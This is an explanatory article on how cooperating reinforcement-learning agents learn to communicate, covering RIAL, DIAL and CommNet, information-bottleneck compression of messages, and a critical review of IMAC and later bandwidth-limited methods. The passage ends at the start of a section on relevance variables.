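# Learned communication among cooperating reinforcement-learning agents: compressing messages with the information bottleneck and combining what is received

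## How cooperating agents learn to send messages

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several agents, or programs that learn by trial and error, act in a shared environment. Cooperating agents all receive the same reward. Each agent often sees only part of the environment, so it can benefit from exchanging messages with its teammates. For a long time, engineers designed these messages by hand. For example, a robot footballer would broadcast its position and its distance from the ball at every step. Since 2016, some researchers have instead used the learning algorithm to determine what agents send. The agents start with a communication channel but no agreed meanings, and they learn what to send as part of learning the task.

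In a small pursuit game, for example, two pursuers and one evader move on a grid, and the team earns its reward when the pursuers close in on the evader from two sides. Only pursuer 1 can see the evader, so without help pursuer 2 can only search. A signal meaning "east" would be enough to send pursuer 2 the right way, but at the start of training no signal means "east". Pursuer 1 must learn to send different signals for different evader positions, and pursuer 2 must learn to act on them, with only the team's reward as feedback. Their protocol is the rule they learn for turning what the sender knows into a message.

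### The decision problem

Researchers usually write such a task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

- a set of n agents (here the two pursuers; the evader follows a fixed rule and belongs to the environment);
- a set of states s, with a distribution over starting states (where everyone stands on the grid);
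- for each agent i, a set of actions aᵢ (four moves, or staying put);
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that the state goes from s to s′ when the agents take the joint action a;
- a reward R(s, a), one number for the whole team;
- for each agent, a set of observations oᵢ, with the probability of each joint observation given the joint action and the new state (pursuer 2's observations leave the evader out);
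- a horizon, which is the number of steps, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Communication adds a set of messages mᵢ for each agent. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), a message reaches the other agents but has no direct effect on the environment or the reward. Other versions attach a penalty to every message. Amato points out that the extra set is a convenience, since we can always include messages in the actions and observations, and their penalties in the reward. Ordinary actions can carry information too. If pursuer 2 can see pursuer 1 running east, it may not need a message giving the direction.

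The agents try to maximise the return, the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over an episode. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 for a capture three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. An agent's policy πᵢ maps its history hᵢ, everything it has seen and done so far, to an action. The history matters because a pursuer that lost sight of the evader one step ago knows much more than one that never saw it, and policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the whole history. The value function V(h) is the expected return from a joint history h if every agent follows its policy from then on. The action-value function Q(h, a) is the expected return if the agents first take the joint action a and then follow their policies.

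With a channel there are two things to learn, how to speak and how to act. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the message as the output of an encoder, mᵢ ~ f(oᵢ; θ_enc), and let the policy depend on observations and messages together. For a single task their goal comes down to

maximise over θ_enc and θ_π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

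The content of the messages appears nowhere in this expression. It matters only through the return.

Only tiny Dec-POMDPs can be solved exactly. In the worst case, the computation required grows essentially doubly exponentially, whereas the problem for a single agent that observes the full state can be solved in polynomial time. The methods therefore approximate policies and values with neural networks and adjust the networks' weights step by step.

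### Learning together, acting apart

Most of these methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use all agents' data and the true state of the environment. After training, each agent acts on its own observations and the messages it receives.

Many communication methods build on one of two learning algorithms, MADDPG or QMIX. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG, which trains each agent's local policy against a central critic, a value network that takes all agents' observations and actions as input. *QMIX* (2018) gives each agent its own action values and combines them through a mixing network in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Agents that each pick their own best action therefore also pick the best joint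 action under the mixed value. Both algorithms are dated. Amato describes MADDPG as no longer widely used and names MAPPO, a more stable method, as the usual choice among those with a central critic.

The test environments are also few. The particle world is a two-dimensional plane with simple physics. In its navigation task, agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In its tag task, also known as predator-prey, several slow pursuers chase a faster evader around obstacles. SMAC is a set of battles from the video game StarCraft in which each unit is an agent with limited sight. Its successor, SMACv2, adds randomness and hides more from each unit. This matters for studying messages because Amato regards the original as nearly fully observable. MAgent is a grid world for large populations, with pursuit and battle tasks.

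### Three early ways to train a channel

The simplest approach treats sending a message as one more action. Foerster and colleagues call this reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL). Each agent's network estimates a value for every possible move and, separately, for every possible message. The agent picks the move and the message with the highest values, with an occasional random choice for exploration, and its teammates receive the message at the next step. If good rewards follow a message, its estimated value goes up, but the sender gets no other feedback on the message.

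Their second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), relies on centralised training. During training, the sender emits a real number instead of a discrete symbol, and this number goes directly into the receiver's network. The two agents then form a single network, so the receiver's error can be backpropagated through the channel to the sender's weights. The channel adds Gaussian noise to the number and applies a function that squashes it to between 0 and 1. At execution, the sender transmits a 1 if the number before squashing is above zero and a 0 otherwise.

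Foerster and colleagues compared RIAL and DIAL on a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, can communicate only through the position of a light switch, and must announce when all of them have been there. By the paper's formula, a single agent has 4 to the power 88,572 possible policies when there are four prisoners. With three agents, every variant found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes and scored well above a baseline that used the same kind of learner without the communication channel. With four, RIAL agents that did not share network weights failed to beat that baseline, and DIAL with shared weights did best. The gap was wider in a game where each of two agents sees a handwritten digit and must name the other's after exchanging four one-bit messages. RIAL failed to learn this game, while DIAL's agents developed a binary code for the digits.

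The third method, CommNet, came out in the same month. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, let every agent broadcast its hidden state h, the vector of internal activations in its network, and give each agent the average of the others:

cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) × (sum of h over all agents except j)

new hⱼ = f(hⱼ, cⱼ)

Here J is the number of agents and f is a small network that all of them share. The agents can repeat the exchange, typically twice, before they act. Everything up to the choice of action is differentiable, so an ordinary policy-gradient update, which makes actions more likely when better-than-expected rewards follow them, also trains the messages. Averaging the messages lets the team grow or shrink without changing the network, but it discards which agent sent which message. Attention over messages later addressed this problem.

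CommNet's results are more mixed than its place in the literature suggests. In one game, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 must each pull a different lever, knowing only their own identity. CommNet agents trained by reinforcement pulled 94% of the maximum number of distinct levers, against 59% for agents without a channel. Pulling levers at random would average 67%, so the baseline was poor, but 94% is well above both figures. At a simulated road junction, where any collision counts as a failure, messages cut the failure rate from 20.6% to 2.2% with the simplest network. Adding memory with a recurrent network lowered the failure rate to 9.4% without messages and 1.6% with them. On a harder map of four connected junctions, messages reduced the failure rate from 26.9% to 22.5%, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs. The advantage of messages grew as the cars' range of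 sight shrank, and with no sight at all the CommNet cars still succeeded 90% of the time.

### One gradient, from receiver to sender

A one-step version of the pursuit game is small enough to trace the receiver's error by hand. The evader is east of pursuer 2 (s = +1) or west of it (s = −1) with equal probability, and only pursuer 1 sees which. Pursuer 1 sends the number m = ws, where w is the only weight in its network. Pursuer 2 then moves east (a = +1) or west (a = −1). The reward is r = sa, which is +1 for a move towards the evader and −1 for a move away. Pursuer 2 predicts the reward of a move as Q = vma, where v is the only weight in its network, and learning reduces the squared error L = (r − Q)².

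Let w = 0.2 and v = 0.5, with the evader to the east and pursuer 2 moving east. Then m = 0.2, Q = 0.1 and r = 1, so the prediction falls short by 0.9. The sensitivity of the loss to the message is

∂L/∂m = −2(r − Q)va = −2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.9

In words, a larger m would have made the receiver's prediction better. This number crosses the channel backwards. On the sender's side the algorithm multiplies it by the effect of w on the message, which is ∂m/∂w = s = 1:

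∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂m × ∂m/∂w = −0.9

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 therefore raises w from 0.2 to 0.29, so the next signal for "east" will be stronger.

If pursuer 2 had instead moved west by mistake, then r = −1, Q = −0.1 and a = −1. The two changes of sign cancel, so ∂L/∂w is again −0.9. In general, ∂L/∂w = −2v(1 − vw) whichever side the evader is on and whichever way the receiver moves, so the sender improves even when the receiver makes a mistake.

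RIAL does not give the sender a gradient like DIAL's. While pursuer 2 moves at random, the reward after any message averages zero, so pursuer 1 has no reason to prefer one message to another. Foerster and colleagues compare the two methods in their appendix, using a reward that depends on two hidden digits and the receiver's action. Until a protocol exists, the expected learning signal for RIAL's sender is zero for every message. DIAL's gradient does not cancel in this way because it depends on what the receiver saw and did.

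Real networks have many weights, but the chain is the same, with two additions. The first is a factor for the slope of the squashing function. The second is the effect a message has on later errors through later messages, which DIAL includes because a message at step t also changes what the receiver sends at step t + 1. This is how the digit agents could learn a code even though the reward arrived only at the last step.

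### Why neither side can learn alone

The sender's gradient, −2v(1 − vw), contains the receiver's weight v as a factor. If pursuer 2 ignores the channel, v is zero and pursuer 1 learns nothing. The receiver's gradient is −2w(1 − vw), so if pursuer 1 sends nothing informative, w is zero and pursuer 2 doesn't learn to listen. If both weights start at zero, they stay there. Small random starting weights are enough for this toy pair to start learning, but in larger problems training can get stuck near this point in many ways.

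The loss is lowest when vw = 1, so w = v = 1 and w = v = −1 work equally well. A positive number can mean east or west, as long as both agents use the same convention. A sender from one training run may therefore be useless or even harmful to a receiver from another. With w = 1 and v = −1, for example, pursuer 2 would run away from the evader every time.

Lowe and colleagues found that agents trained separately can fail to learn even simple communication. In their particle-world task, a speaker sees which of three coloured landmarks is the target and only has to report its colour to a listener, which sees the landmarks but doesn't know which one to visit. They applied five standard single-agent methods to each agent separately. After 25,000 episodes, the listener reached the target between 13.6% and 32.0% of the time, depending on the method, while choosing a landmark at random would succeed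 about a third of the time. The researchers observed listeners that ignored the speaker and settled in the middle of the landmarks. With the best of the five methods, the speaker sent the same symbol whatever the target. They suspect the learning signal was inconsistent, because the speaker is penalised when it names the right colour but the listener goes the wrong way. Consistent with this, the same kind of method could learn a simpler version in which the listener only had to reproduce the speaker's observation in one step.

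MADDPG reached 84.0% on the full task without passing gradients through the communication channel. Its critic takes the speaker's message as an input alongside the listener's observation and action, so the speaker can follow the critic's gradient with respect to its message. Later work often combines gradients from the critic with gradients passed through the channel. For example, Zhu and colleagues update each sender's messages with gradients from the receivers' policy networks and from the critics.

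### What the task reward leaves in a message

Both routes reward useful content. Neither charges for useless content. To see this in the one-step game, let pursuer 1 also observe the colour of the tile it stands on, u = +1 or −1, which has no bearing on the evader. It sends a second number, zu, which pursuer 2 weights by v′. The average loss becomes

(1 − vw)² + (v′z)²

Learning pushes the product v′z towards zero, and the product can reach zero through the receiver's weight v′ alone. The loss then no longer depends on z, so pursuer 1 keeps broadcasting tile colours indefinitely.

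Amato cites a theoretical result that when communication is instantaneous, free and noiseless, agents do best by sharing all their observations at every step. Broadcasting everything becomes a problem when bandwidth is scarce or the team is large. Ten agents that all broadcast produce 90 deliveries per step, and a hundred produce 9,900. Wittner's review of 29 publications, *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists redundancy, noise and fast-growing overhead among the weaknesses of full broadcasting, but finds that it consistently beats no communication. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) notes that RIAL, DIAL and CommNet were all tested in environments with few agents, so these early experiments were poorly suited to revealing the problem.

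Two features of the 2016 methods weakly discourage surplus content in messages. DIAL's noise limits how many distinct signals can get through, and Foerster and colleagues estimate that a noise level above 2 leaves a channel of effectively one bit. Below that limit, however, surplus content is still not penalized. In CommNet, Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that many messages at the road junction were close to zero even when the sender's hidden state was not. They attributed this to the shared channel, which averages messages, so one agent's unnecessary output can obscure another's message. Agents can evidently learn some restraint without any penalty, but this depends on how the receiver combines messages. The information bottleneck instead adds an explicit compression penalty to the loss.

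### Measuring what a message carries

A penalty on content needs a measure of content, and information theory supplies one. Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, set out the standard definitions. The entropy of a random quantity X is the average uncertainty about it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If the evader is equally likely to be in any of four quadrants, each term contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits. If pursuer 2 already knows the quadrant, the entropy is 0.

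Mutual information is the amount by which a message M reduces that uncertainty on average:

I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M)

Here H(X|M) is the uncertainty about X that remains after the message M arrives. Suppose the evader is east or west with equal probability, so H(X) is 1 bit, and pursuer 1 reports the wrong side one time in ten. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits, even though the message takes one bit to send.

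The third quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions p and q over the same set of messages:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(m) log₂ [p(m)/q(m)]

When the evader is east, the error-prone sender sends "east" with probability 0.9 and "west" with probability 0.1. Against a reference that gives each word probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or 0.53 bits. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Swapping them changes the result, here to 0.74 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats; 0.53 bits is 0.37 nats.

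Mutual information is the KL divergence between the sender's message distribution for a particular observation and its overall message distribution, averaged over observations. In the example, the overall distribution is an even split between the two words, and both sides of the grid give the same divergence. The average therefore equals the divergence for each side, which is why 0.53 appeared twice. Mutual information is zero when the sender's messages have the same distribution whatever it observes, and any dependence on the observation increases it. Dependence on a tile's colour increases it just as much as dependence on the evader's position.

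## The information bottleneck applied to a message

If pursuer 1 were only penalized for everything its messages reveal, it would learn to stay silent, so training must also reward useful content. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) combines the penalty and the reward in one expression. It starts with a signal X and a second quantity Y, the relevance variable, which the compressed signal should still predict. If X is recorded speech, Y could be the transcript. The transcript's entropy is orders of magnitude lower than that of the sound, so a code can discard most of the recording without losing a word. If Y is the speaker's identity instead, the code should keep different features of the recording.

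For a message, X is what the sender observes and M is what it sends. The protocol is a set of probabilities p(m|x), the chance of sending m after observing x. The aim is to choose them so as to

maximise I(M;Y) − β I(X;M)

I(M;Y) is the relevance term and I(X;M) is the compression term. The compression term is weighted by β, so sending one more bit about the observation improves the objective if it adds more than β bits about Y.

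Tishby and colleagues put β on the relevance term instead, minimising I(X;M) − βI(M;Y), so a larger β keeps more detail. Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, put β on the compression term and warn readers about the other convention in a footnote. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) use both conventions in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, attaching β to relevance in their objective and to compression in their training loss.

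### Four reports of one evader

Suppose pursuer 1 sees the evader in one of four quadrants of the grid, against one of eight patterns of scenery. All 32 combinations are equally likely, so the observation has 5 bits of entropy, 2 for the quadrant and 3 for the scenery. Let Y be the quadrant. Pursuer 1 could send its whole observation, only the quadrant, only the half of the grid (east or west), or the same symbol every time, which conveys no information.

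| Message | I(X;M) | I(M;Y) | Score | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy everything | 5 | 2 | 2 − 5β | 1.5 | −0.5 | −5.5 |
| Name the quadrant | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2β | 1.8 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Name the half | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0, copying everything scores the same as naming the quadrant, which is why messages trained on the task reward alone still contained tile colours. Naming the quadrant scores highest for any β between 0 and 1, and staying silent scores highest above 1.

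When β is below 1, no message, even a noisy one, scores higher than naming the quadrant. Pursuer 1 computes M from X alone, so M cannot carry more information about the quadrant than about the whole observation: I(M;Y) ≤ I(X;M). The score is therefore at most (1 − β) × I(M;Y). Since I(M;Y) cannot exceed 2 bits, the score is at most 2(1 − β) when β is below 1, and naming the quadrant reaches that maximum. When β is above 1, no message scores above zero.

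Naming the half ties with naming the quadrant and with silence at β = 1, and does worse than one of them at every other β. The second bit about the quadrant adds the same penalty and the same benefit as the first, so if one is worth sending, both are. This would change if the first bit led to most of the captures, but the bottleneck cannot represent that while Y is simply the quadrant.

Tishby and colleagues also derived the general form of the best protocol. With natural logarithms and β on the compression term, it is

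p(m|x) = [p(m)/Z(x)] × exp( −D(p(y|x)‖p(y|m)) / β )

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The divergence D measures how much the message and the observation differ in what they imply about Y, and the sender favours messages for which this difference is small. The observation affects the message probabilities only through p(y|x). Two observations with the evader in the same quadrant but different scenery have the same p(y|x), so pursuer 1 sends the same messages with the same probabilities for both, without being told which part of the picture is scenery.

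The formula does not give the protocol directly, because p(m) and p(y|m) on the right-hand side depend on the protocol. Tishby and colleagues solve it by starting from a guess and updating the three distributions in turn. This requires a table of every observation and its probability, which is feasible for 32 observations.

### A penalty that a network can compute

Written as an average over observations and messages, the compression term is

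I(X;M) = E[ log p(m|x)/p(m) ], where p(m) = Σ p(x) p(m|x)

The sender's network supplies p(m|x) for the current observation. The marginal p(m) is harder to compute because it averages p(m|x) over every observation the sender might have had. In the quadrant game, that average is a sum of 32 terms. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an inspection task as a test, in which each agent sees a patch of 17 × 17 cells with three possible values per cell. That allows about 10¹³⁸ patches. Their probabilities are unknown and shift whenever the agents' policies change.

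Alemi and colleagues replace the marginal with a fixed distribution z(m), the prior, which the researcher chooses in advance. To see what this does, multiply and divide by z(m) inside the logarithm:

I(X;M) = E[ log p(m|x)/z(m) ] − E[ log p(m)/z(m) ]

The first average is the divergence of the sender's message distribution from the prior, averaged over observations. The second is D(p(m)‖z(m)), the divergence of the marginal from the prior. A KL divergence is never negative, so leaving out the second average can only make the total larger:

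I(X;M) ≤ E[ D(p(m|x)‖z(m)) ]

The right-hand side is the KL penalty. Computing it requires only the sender's network and the prior, both of which are available at every training step. It exceeds the mutual information by D(p(m)‖z(m)), so the bound is exact when the prior equals the marginal. Tishby and colleagues prove the equivalent statement that the true marginal is the choice of z(m) that minimizes the average divergence.

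The gap can be large enough to change which message is preferred. As an example, suppose pursuer 1 has an alphabet of 32 symbols, with a uniform prior over them. All quantities below are in bits.

| Sender | I(X;M) | KL penalty | Gap | Entropy H(M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Names the quadrant, one symbol each | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Names the quadrant, picking at random among 8 synonyms | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
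| Sends a random symbol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Always sends the same symbol | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Under this prior, a sender that names the quadrant with four fixed symbols incurs the same penalty as one that copies everything, although it reveals 3 bits less. It can lower its penalty to the 2 bits it actually reveals by choosing at random among eight interchangeable symbols for each quadrant. The penalty therefore encourages the sender to discard scenery, but also to spread its messages over the whole prior, and it is lowest when the sender ignores what it observes and draws its message at random from the prior.

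Real-valued messages usually get a Gaussian prior, because the divergence between two Gaussians has a simple formula. For each number d in the message the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the sender transmits μ + σε, where ε is fresh random noise. The noise does not depend on the network's weights, so gradients pass through the sum as if ε were a constant. With a prior of mean zero and standard deviation σ₀, the penalty in nats is, as Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out,

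½ Σ [ (σ² + μ²)/σ₀² − 1 + ln(σ₀²/σ²) ], summed over the numbers in the message

The μ² term penalizes moving a message away from zero, and the logarithm penalizes precision, growing without limit as σ approaches zero. Duan and colleagues stress that noise alone does not compress a message. Without the penalty, a network can shrink σ towards zero and store any amount of detail in μ. Alemi and colleagues saw this in practice when their encoder became nearly deterministic as β went to zero.

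Suppose pursuer 1 reports which side of the grid the evader is on with a single number, centred on +0.8 for east and −0.8 for west, with σ = 0.6 and σ₀ = 1. The penalty is 0.74 bits and the true mutual information is 0.68 bits, so the bound is close. If pursuer 1 added 5 to every message, pursuer 2 would learn exactly as much, but the penalty would rise to 18.8 bits. Training tends to remove such an offset because it increases the penalty without adding information. Even so, the size of a KL penalty during training does not measure how much information the messages carry.

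Alemi and colleagues tested the penalty on recognising handwritten digits, where the label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. With β = 0.001 the error rate was 1.13%, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without the penalty. Above a β of about 0.01 the error rose steeply, which they link to fewer than 3.3 bits getting through. The corresponding failure in the quadrant game is that sending nothing scores best. The best results came with a penalty of roughly 10 to 100 bits, far more than the label needs.

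### IMAC: the return takes the place of relevance

Wang, He and colleagues (2020) introduced Informative Multi-Agent Communication (IMAC), the first full application of the information bottleneck to learned messages, in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*. They credit an earlier group with sketching the idea in an appendix. That sketch penalised the effect of one agent's messages on another's policy but did not consider limited bandwidth.

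At each step an IMAC agent joins its own observation to what it last received, giving features hᵢ. A protocol network turns hᵢ into a Gaussian distribution over messages. The agent sends a sample, a scheduler combines the messages for each receiver, and the receiver's policy chooses an action. Training follows MADDPG, with its central critic Q. The goal for agent i is to

maximise E[ Qᵢ(o₁,…,oₙ, a₁,…,aₙ) ] subject to I(Hᵢ;Mᵢ) ≤ I_c

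where I_c is the largest amount of information a message may carry about its sender's features. There is no separate Y. A message is relevant if it raises the expected return, which is one of several possible choices of relevance variable. Wang and colleagues turn the constraint into a price, as one does with a Lagrange multiplier, and then replace the mutual information with the KL penalty:

maximise E[ Qᵢ ] − β E[ D(p(mᵢ|hᵢ)‖z(mᵢ)) ]

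The penalty is never smaller than the mutual information I(Hᵢ;Mᵢ), so increasing this expression raises a lower bound on the true objective, which contains I(Hᵢ;Mᵢ) itself. The critic's gradient reaches the sender through the receiver's action, and the penalty's gradient acts on the sender directly. IMAC penalizes its scheduler in the same way.

Replacing I(M;Y) with the return changes which message scores highest in the quadrant game. Suppose the team's average return is 10 when pursuer 2 knows the quadrant, 8 when it knows the half and 4 when it knows nothing. If the penalty is β times the exact mutual information, the scores are 10 − 2β, 8 − β and 4. Naming the quadrant now scores highest up to β = 2, naming the half between 2 and 4, and sending nothing above 4. The partial message has its own range because the first bit raises the return by 4 units and the second by only 2. β is also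 now in units of return per bit, so doubling every reward would double the β at which each message takes over. A value that works in one task is therefore a poor guide to β in another.

*Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* fixes β beforehand in its experiments. To enforce the constraint strictly, IMAC would have to adjust β during training until the messages carried no more than I_c, but its algorithm has no such step. The fixed β therefore penalizes information without guaranteeing that the messages stay within I_c.

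### From bandwidth to entropy

Wang and colleagues also wanted the penalty to keep messages within the capacity of a physical channel. Their argument has four steps.

1. A noiseless channel with a bandwidth of B hertz and K distinguishable signal levels carries at most 2B log₂ K bits per second.
2. By Shannon's source coding theorem, encoding a message takes at least H(M) bits on average.
3. An agent that sends n messages per second therefore needs H(M) ≤ (2B log₂ K)/n.
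4. The distribution of M is unknown, but among all distributions with variance σ² the Gaussian has the largest entropy, ½ log(2πeσ²). Limiting the variance therefore limits the entropy.

For example, with B = 50, K = 4 and 100 messages per second, each message can have at most 2 bits of entropy, just enough to specify one of four quadrants.

For messages drawn from a finite alphabet, the first three steps are sound. It does not follow that penalising mutual information brings the entropy down. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016), which develops a variant that charges for the entropy of the code instead, states the relation between them:

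I(X;M) = H(M) − H(M|X) ≤ H(M)

A limit on entropy is thus also a limit on mutual information, but a limit on mutual information does not limit entropy. Among the senders with 32 symbols, the one that transmits random symbols has zero mutual information and 5 bits of entropy, so it needs 5 bits of channel for every message even though it tells its teammate nothing. The sender with eight synonyms per quadrant also needs 5 bits per message, but conveys only 2 bits of information. Tishby and colleagues had already pointed out that mutual information differs from the entropy of the code, and that one does not normally want to minimise the entropy. An engineer with a narrow channel does want to minimise it, but the bottleneck penalises mutual information instead.

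IMAC connects mutual information to entropy by replacing the marginal p(m) with the prior z(m). If the sender's messages, taken over all observations, were distributed like the prior, their entropy would equal the prior's entropy, which the researcher sets by choosing the prior's variance. The penalty encourages this match because it equals the mutual information plus D(p(m)‖z(m)), which grows as the message distribution diverges from the prior. This second term makes the penalty a less accurate measure of information, but it also gives IMAC some control over entropy.

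However, the penalty also pushes the messages' entropy up if it starts out below the prior's, and constant silence would incur an infinite penalty. With a prior of variance 1 and a very large β, every message distribution approaches the prior, and pursuer 1 ends up broadcasting Gaussian noise with a differential entropy of 2.05 bits.

Differential entropy, the version of entropy for real numbers, depends on their scale. Multiplying every message by 10 adds 3.3 bits to the entropy, yet the receiver can divide by 10 and lose nothing. Differential entropy can also be negative. For example, a Gaussian with variance 0.01 has −1.3 bits. Converting it to a number of transmitted bits requires specifying how finely the channel rounds each number. Rounding a Gaussian of variance 1 to steps of 0.01 takes about 8.7 bits, and finer steps take more. The 2019 proof by Wang and colleagues includes a term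 for this rounding, but the limit they apply afterwards omits it.

The scale problem also affects how IMAC simulates a narrow channel. At execution, a layer modelled on batch normalisation shrinks the messages until their variance fits the limit. In the paper's example, it multiplies each number by 0.8 to reduce the variance from 5 to 3.2. This loses no information unless the channel also rounds the numbers, but the receivers were trained on the larger messages and may act badly on the smaller ones. The target of 3.2 is also doubtful, because the paper's formula gives a variance of about 0.1 for a channel with four levels, a bandwidth of 100 and a thousand messages per second.

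*Event-Triggered Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication under Limited-bandwidth Constraint* (2020) uses the same reasoning to limit how often agents send. It estimates the entropy of a message from its variance, works out how many symbols per second the channel can carry, and divides that capacity among the agents to get a maximum probability of sending at each step. Overestimating the entropy is harmless here because it only makes the limit stricter. The Gaussian estimate still depends on the message's scale, and below a variance of about 0.06 it is negative, which makes the limit meaningless.

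### What IMAC achieved in its own tests

Wang and colleagues trained teams of 3, 5 and 10 agents on the particle world's navigation task for 100,000 episodes. In the two larger teams, each agent saw only the nearest three agents and landmarks. They compared IMAC with four other methods in which agents communicate. TarMAC weights messages by attention, GACML uses gates to decide which agents send, SchedNet selects a few senders at each step, and the fourth is MADDPG with an added communication channel. IMAC learned faster than all four and kept its lead in the larger teams. The paper reports these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. With three agents, the plotted range of reward is −55 to −40, so the methods differ by only a few points.

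The IMAC paper argues that the messages were effective, citing the criterion that adding a channel should raise reward. This experiment cannot show such a rise, because every method compared communicates. It does support the narrower claim that IMAC learned faster than the alternatives, because of either its messages or the penalty's effect on training.

Wang and colleagues then simulated a bandwidth limit by shrinking the messages at execution. Without the limit, IMAC agents trained with prior variances of 1, 5 and 10 did as well as MADDPG with its unpenalised channel. With it, MADDPG's rewards collapsed, while IMAC's fell less. Wang and colleagues conclude that IMAC discards useless information without harming performance. The test does not distinguish this from an equally good explanation, which is that IMAC had learned messages already close to the target scale, so shrinking changed them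 less.

The StarCraft experiments added the penalty to QMIX in battles of three marines against three and eight against eight. QMIX with IMAC started level with or behind QMIX with an unrestricted channel and finished ahead. The curves cover 200 episodes, compared with 100,000 in navigation, and again none shows a team without messages. The battles come from the original SMAC, so they are also a weak test of whether messages matter. The results do show that the penalty works with a second learning algorithm. A version of MADDPG adapted to StarCraft's discrete actions never earned a positive reward.

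The ablation on navigation tested prior variances of 0.25, 1, 5 and 10, and a variance of 1 gave the best rewards. Wang and colleagues explain that a smaller variance compresses too much and a larger one lets redundant content through. They report a similar pattern for β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and conclude that moderate compression is best.

This explanation fits the objective for β but does not follow for the prior variance, because the KL penalty depends only on the ratios μ/σ₀ and σ/σ₀. In an example from Duan and colleagues, a message number has mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Its penalty is 12.5 nats under a prior with σ₀ = 1, and about 1,297 nats when σ₀ is 0.1. If the sender divides both the mean and the noise by ten, the penalty falls back to 12.5 nats and the message carries as much information as before. Unless something fixes the scale, a narrower prior therefore encourages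 smaller messages, not less informative ones. Duan and colleagues partly fix the scale by setting a lower limit on σ. The effect of the prior in IMAC's ablation may owe more to how easily networks learn with inputs of different sizes, for which a variance of about 1 is a common choice.

### Objections from later work

Papers from 2026 treat IMAC as a historical starting point and cite it mostly to explain what they do differently. Farooq and Iqbal object that its messages are continuous, that it sets no explicit limit on bandwidth, and that its agents don't learn when to send. One of their baselines was a bottleneck method with continuous messages. They ran the comparison in a search-and-rescue game with four agents on a 20 × 20 grid and averaged the results over eight training runs.

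| Method | Success rate | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.8% | 0 |
| Full communication | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Continuous bottleneck | 28.8% | 2,616 |
| Farooq and Iqbal's method | 38.8% | 800 |

The continuous bottleneck cut traffic by less than 7% and lowered the success rate by 6.4 percentage points, even though the researchers had tuned β for it. The small saving is to be expected from a penalty on mutual information, because a real number takes up the same space on the channel however little information it carries. The researchers' own method sends codes from a small fixed set, and only when a gate opens. The evidence comes from one artificial task, and the baseline is a generic bottleneck rather than IMAC's full system.

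Duan and colleagues make the related criticism that information-theoretic methods in general regulate how much information a message carries but not how many numbers it contains. A radio that can transmit only 5 numbers per step cannot transmit a 50-number message in one step, even if the message carries little information.

Vindbjerg and colleagues object that IMAC's encoder produces all the numbers of a message at once, so nothing puts the important ones first, and a message cut off in transit may be useless. They tested an IMAC-style encoder, without the rest of IMAC, on a task in which three agents map a grid and inspect objects. Its average return was −7.3 with the full message, against −1.1 for MADDPG and −0.1 for CommNet. These figures are too noisy to rank the methods, with a standard deviation of 23.0 for the bottleneck and only three training runs each. The results do not support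 the objection either, since the encoder averaged −6.2 when only the first quarter of each message was delivered, no worse than with the full message. Either the first quarter already held what the team needed, or the team made little use of its messages.

In *RAVEN*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) group IMAC with methods that shorten messages using an information-theoretic penalty but otherwise let gradients from the task determine the content. They instead require each symbol to preserve the differences between the receiver's action values in its own situation. With four symbols, or 2 bits per message, they raised the capture rate in a predator–prey task from 53.2% without communication to 96.0%. A penalty limits how much information a sender may pass on, but at 2 bits, performance depends almost entirely on which information the sender keeps.

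## What counts as relevant to the task

A bottleneck trained on labelled data has an obvious relevance variable, the label. Cooperating reinforcement learners have only their reward, so the designer must choose what the messages should be informative about. Researchers have used the return, the receiver's action, the next reward and later states of the environment. These targets differ most in how they treat information that matters only later.

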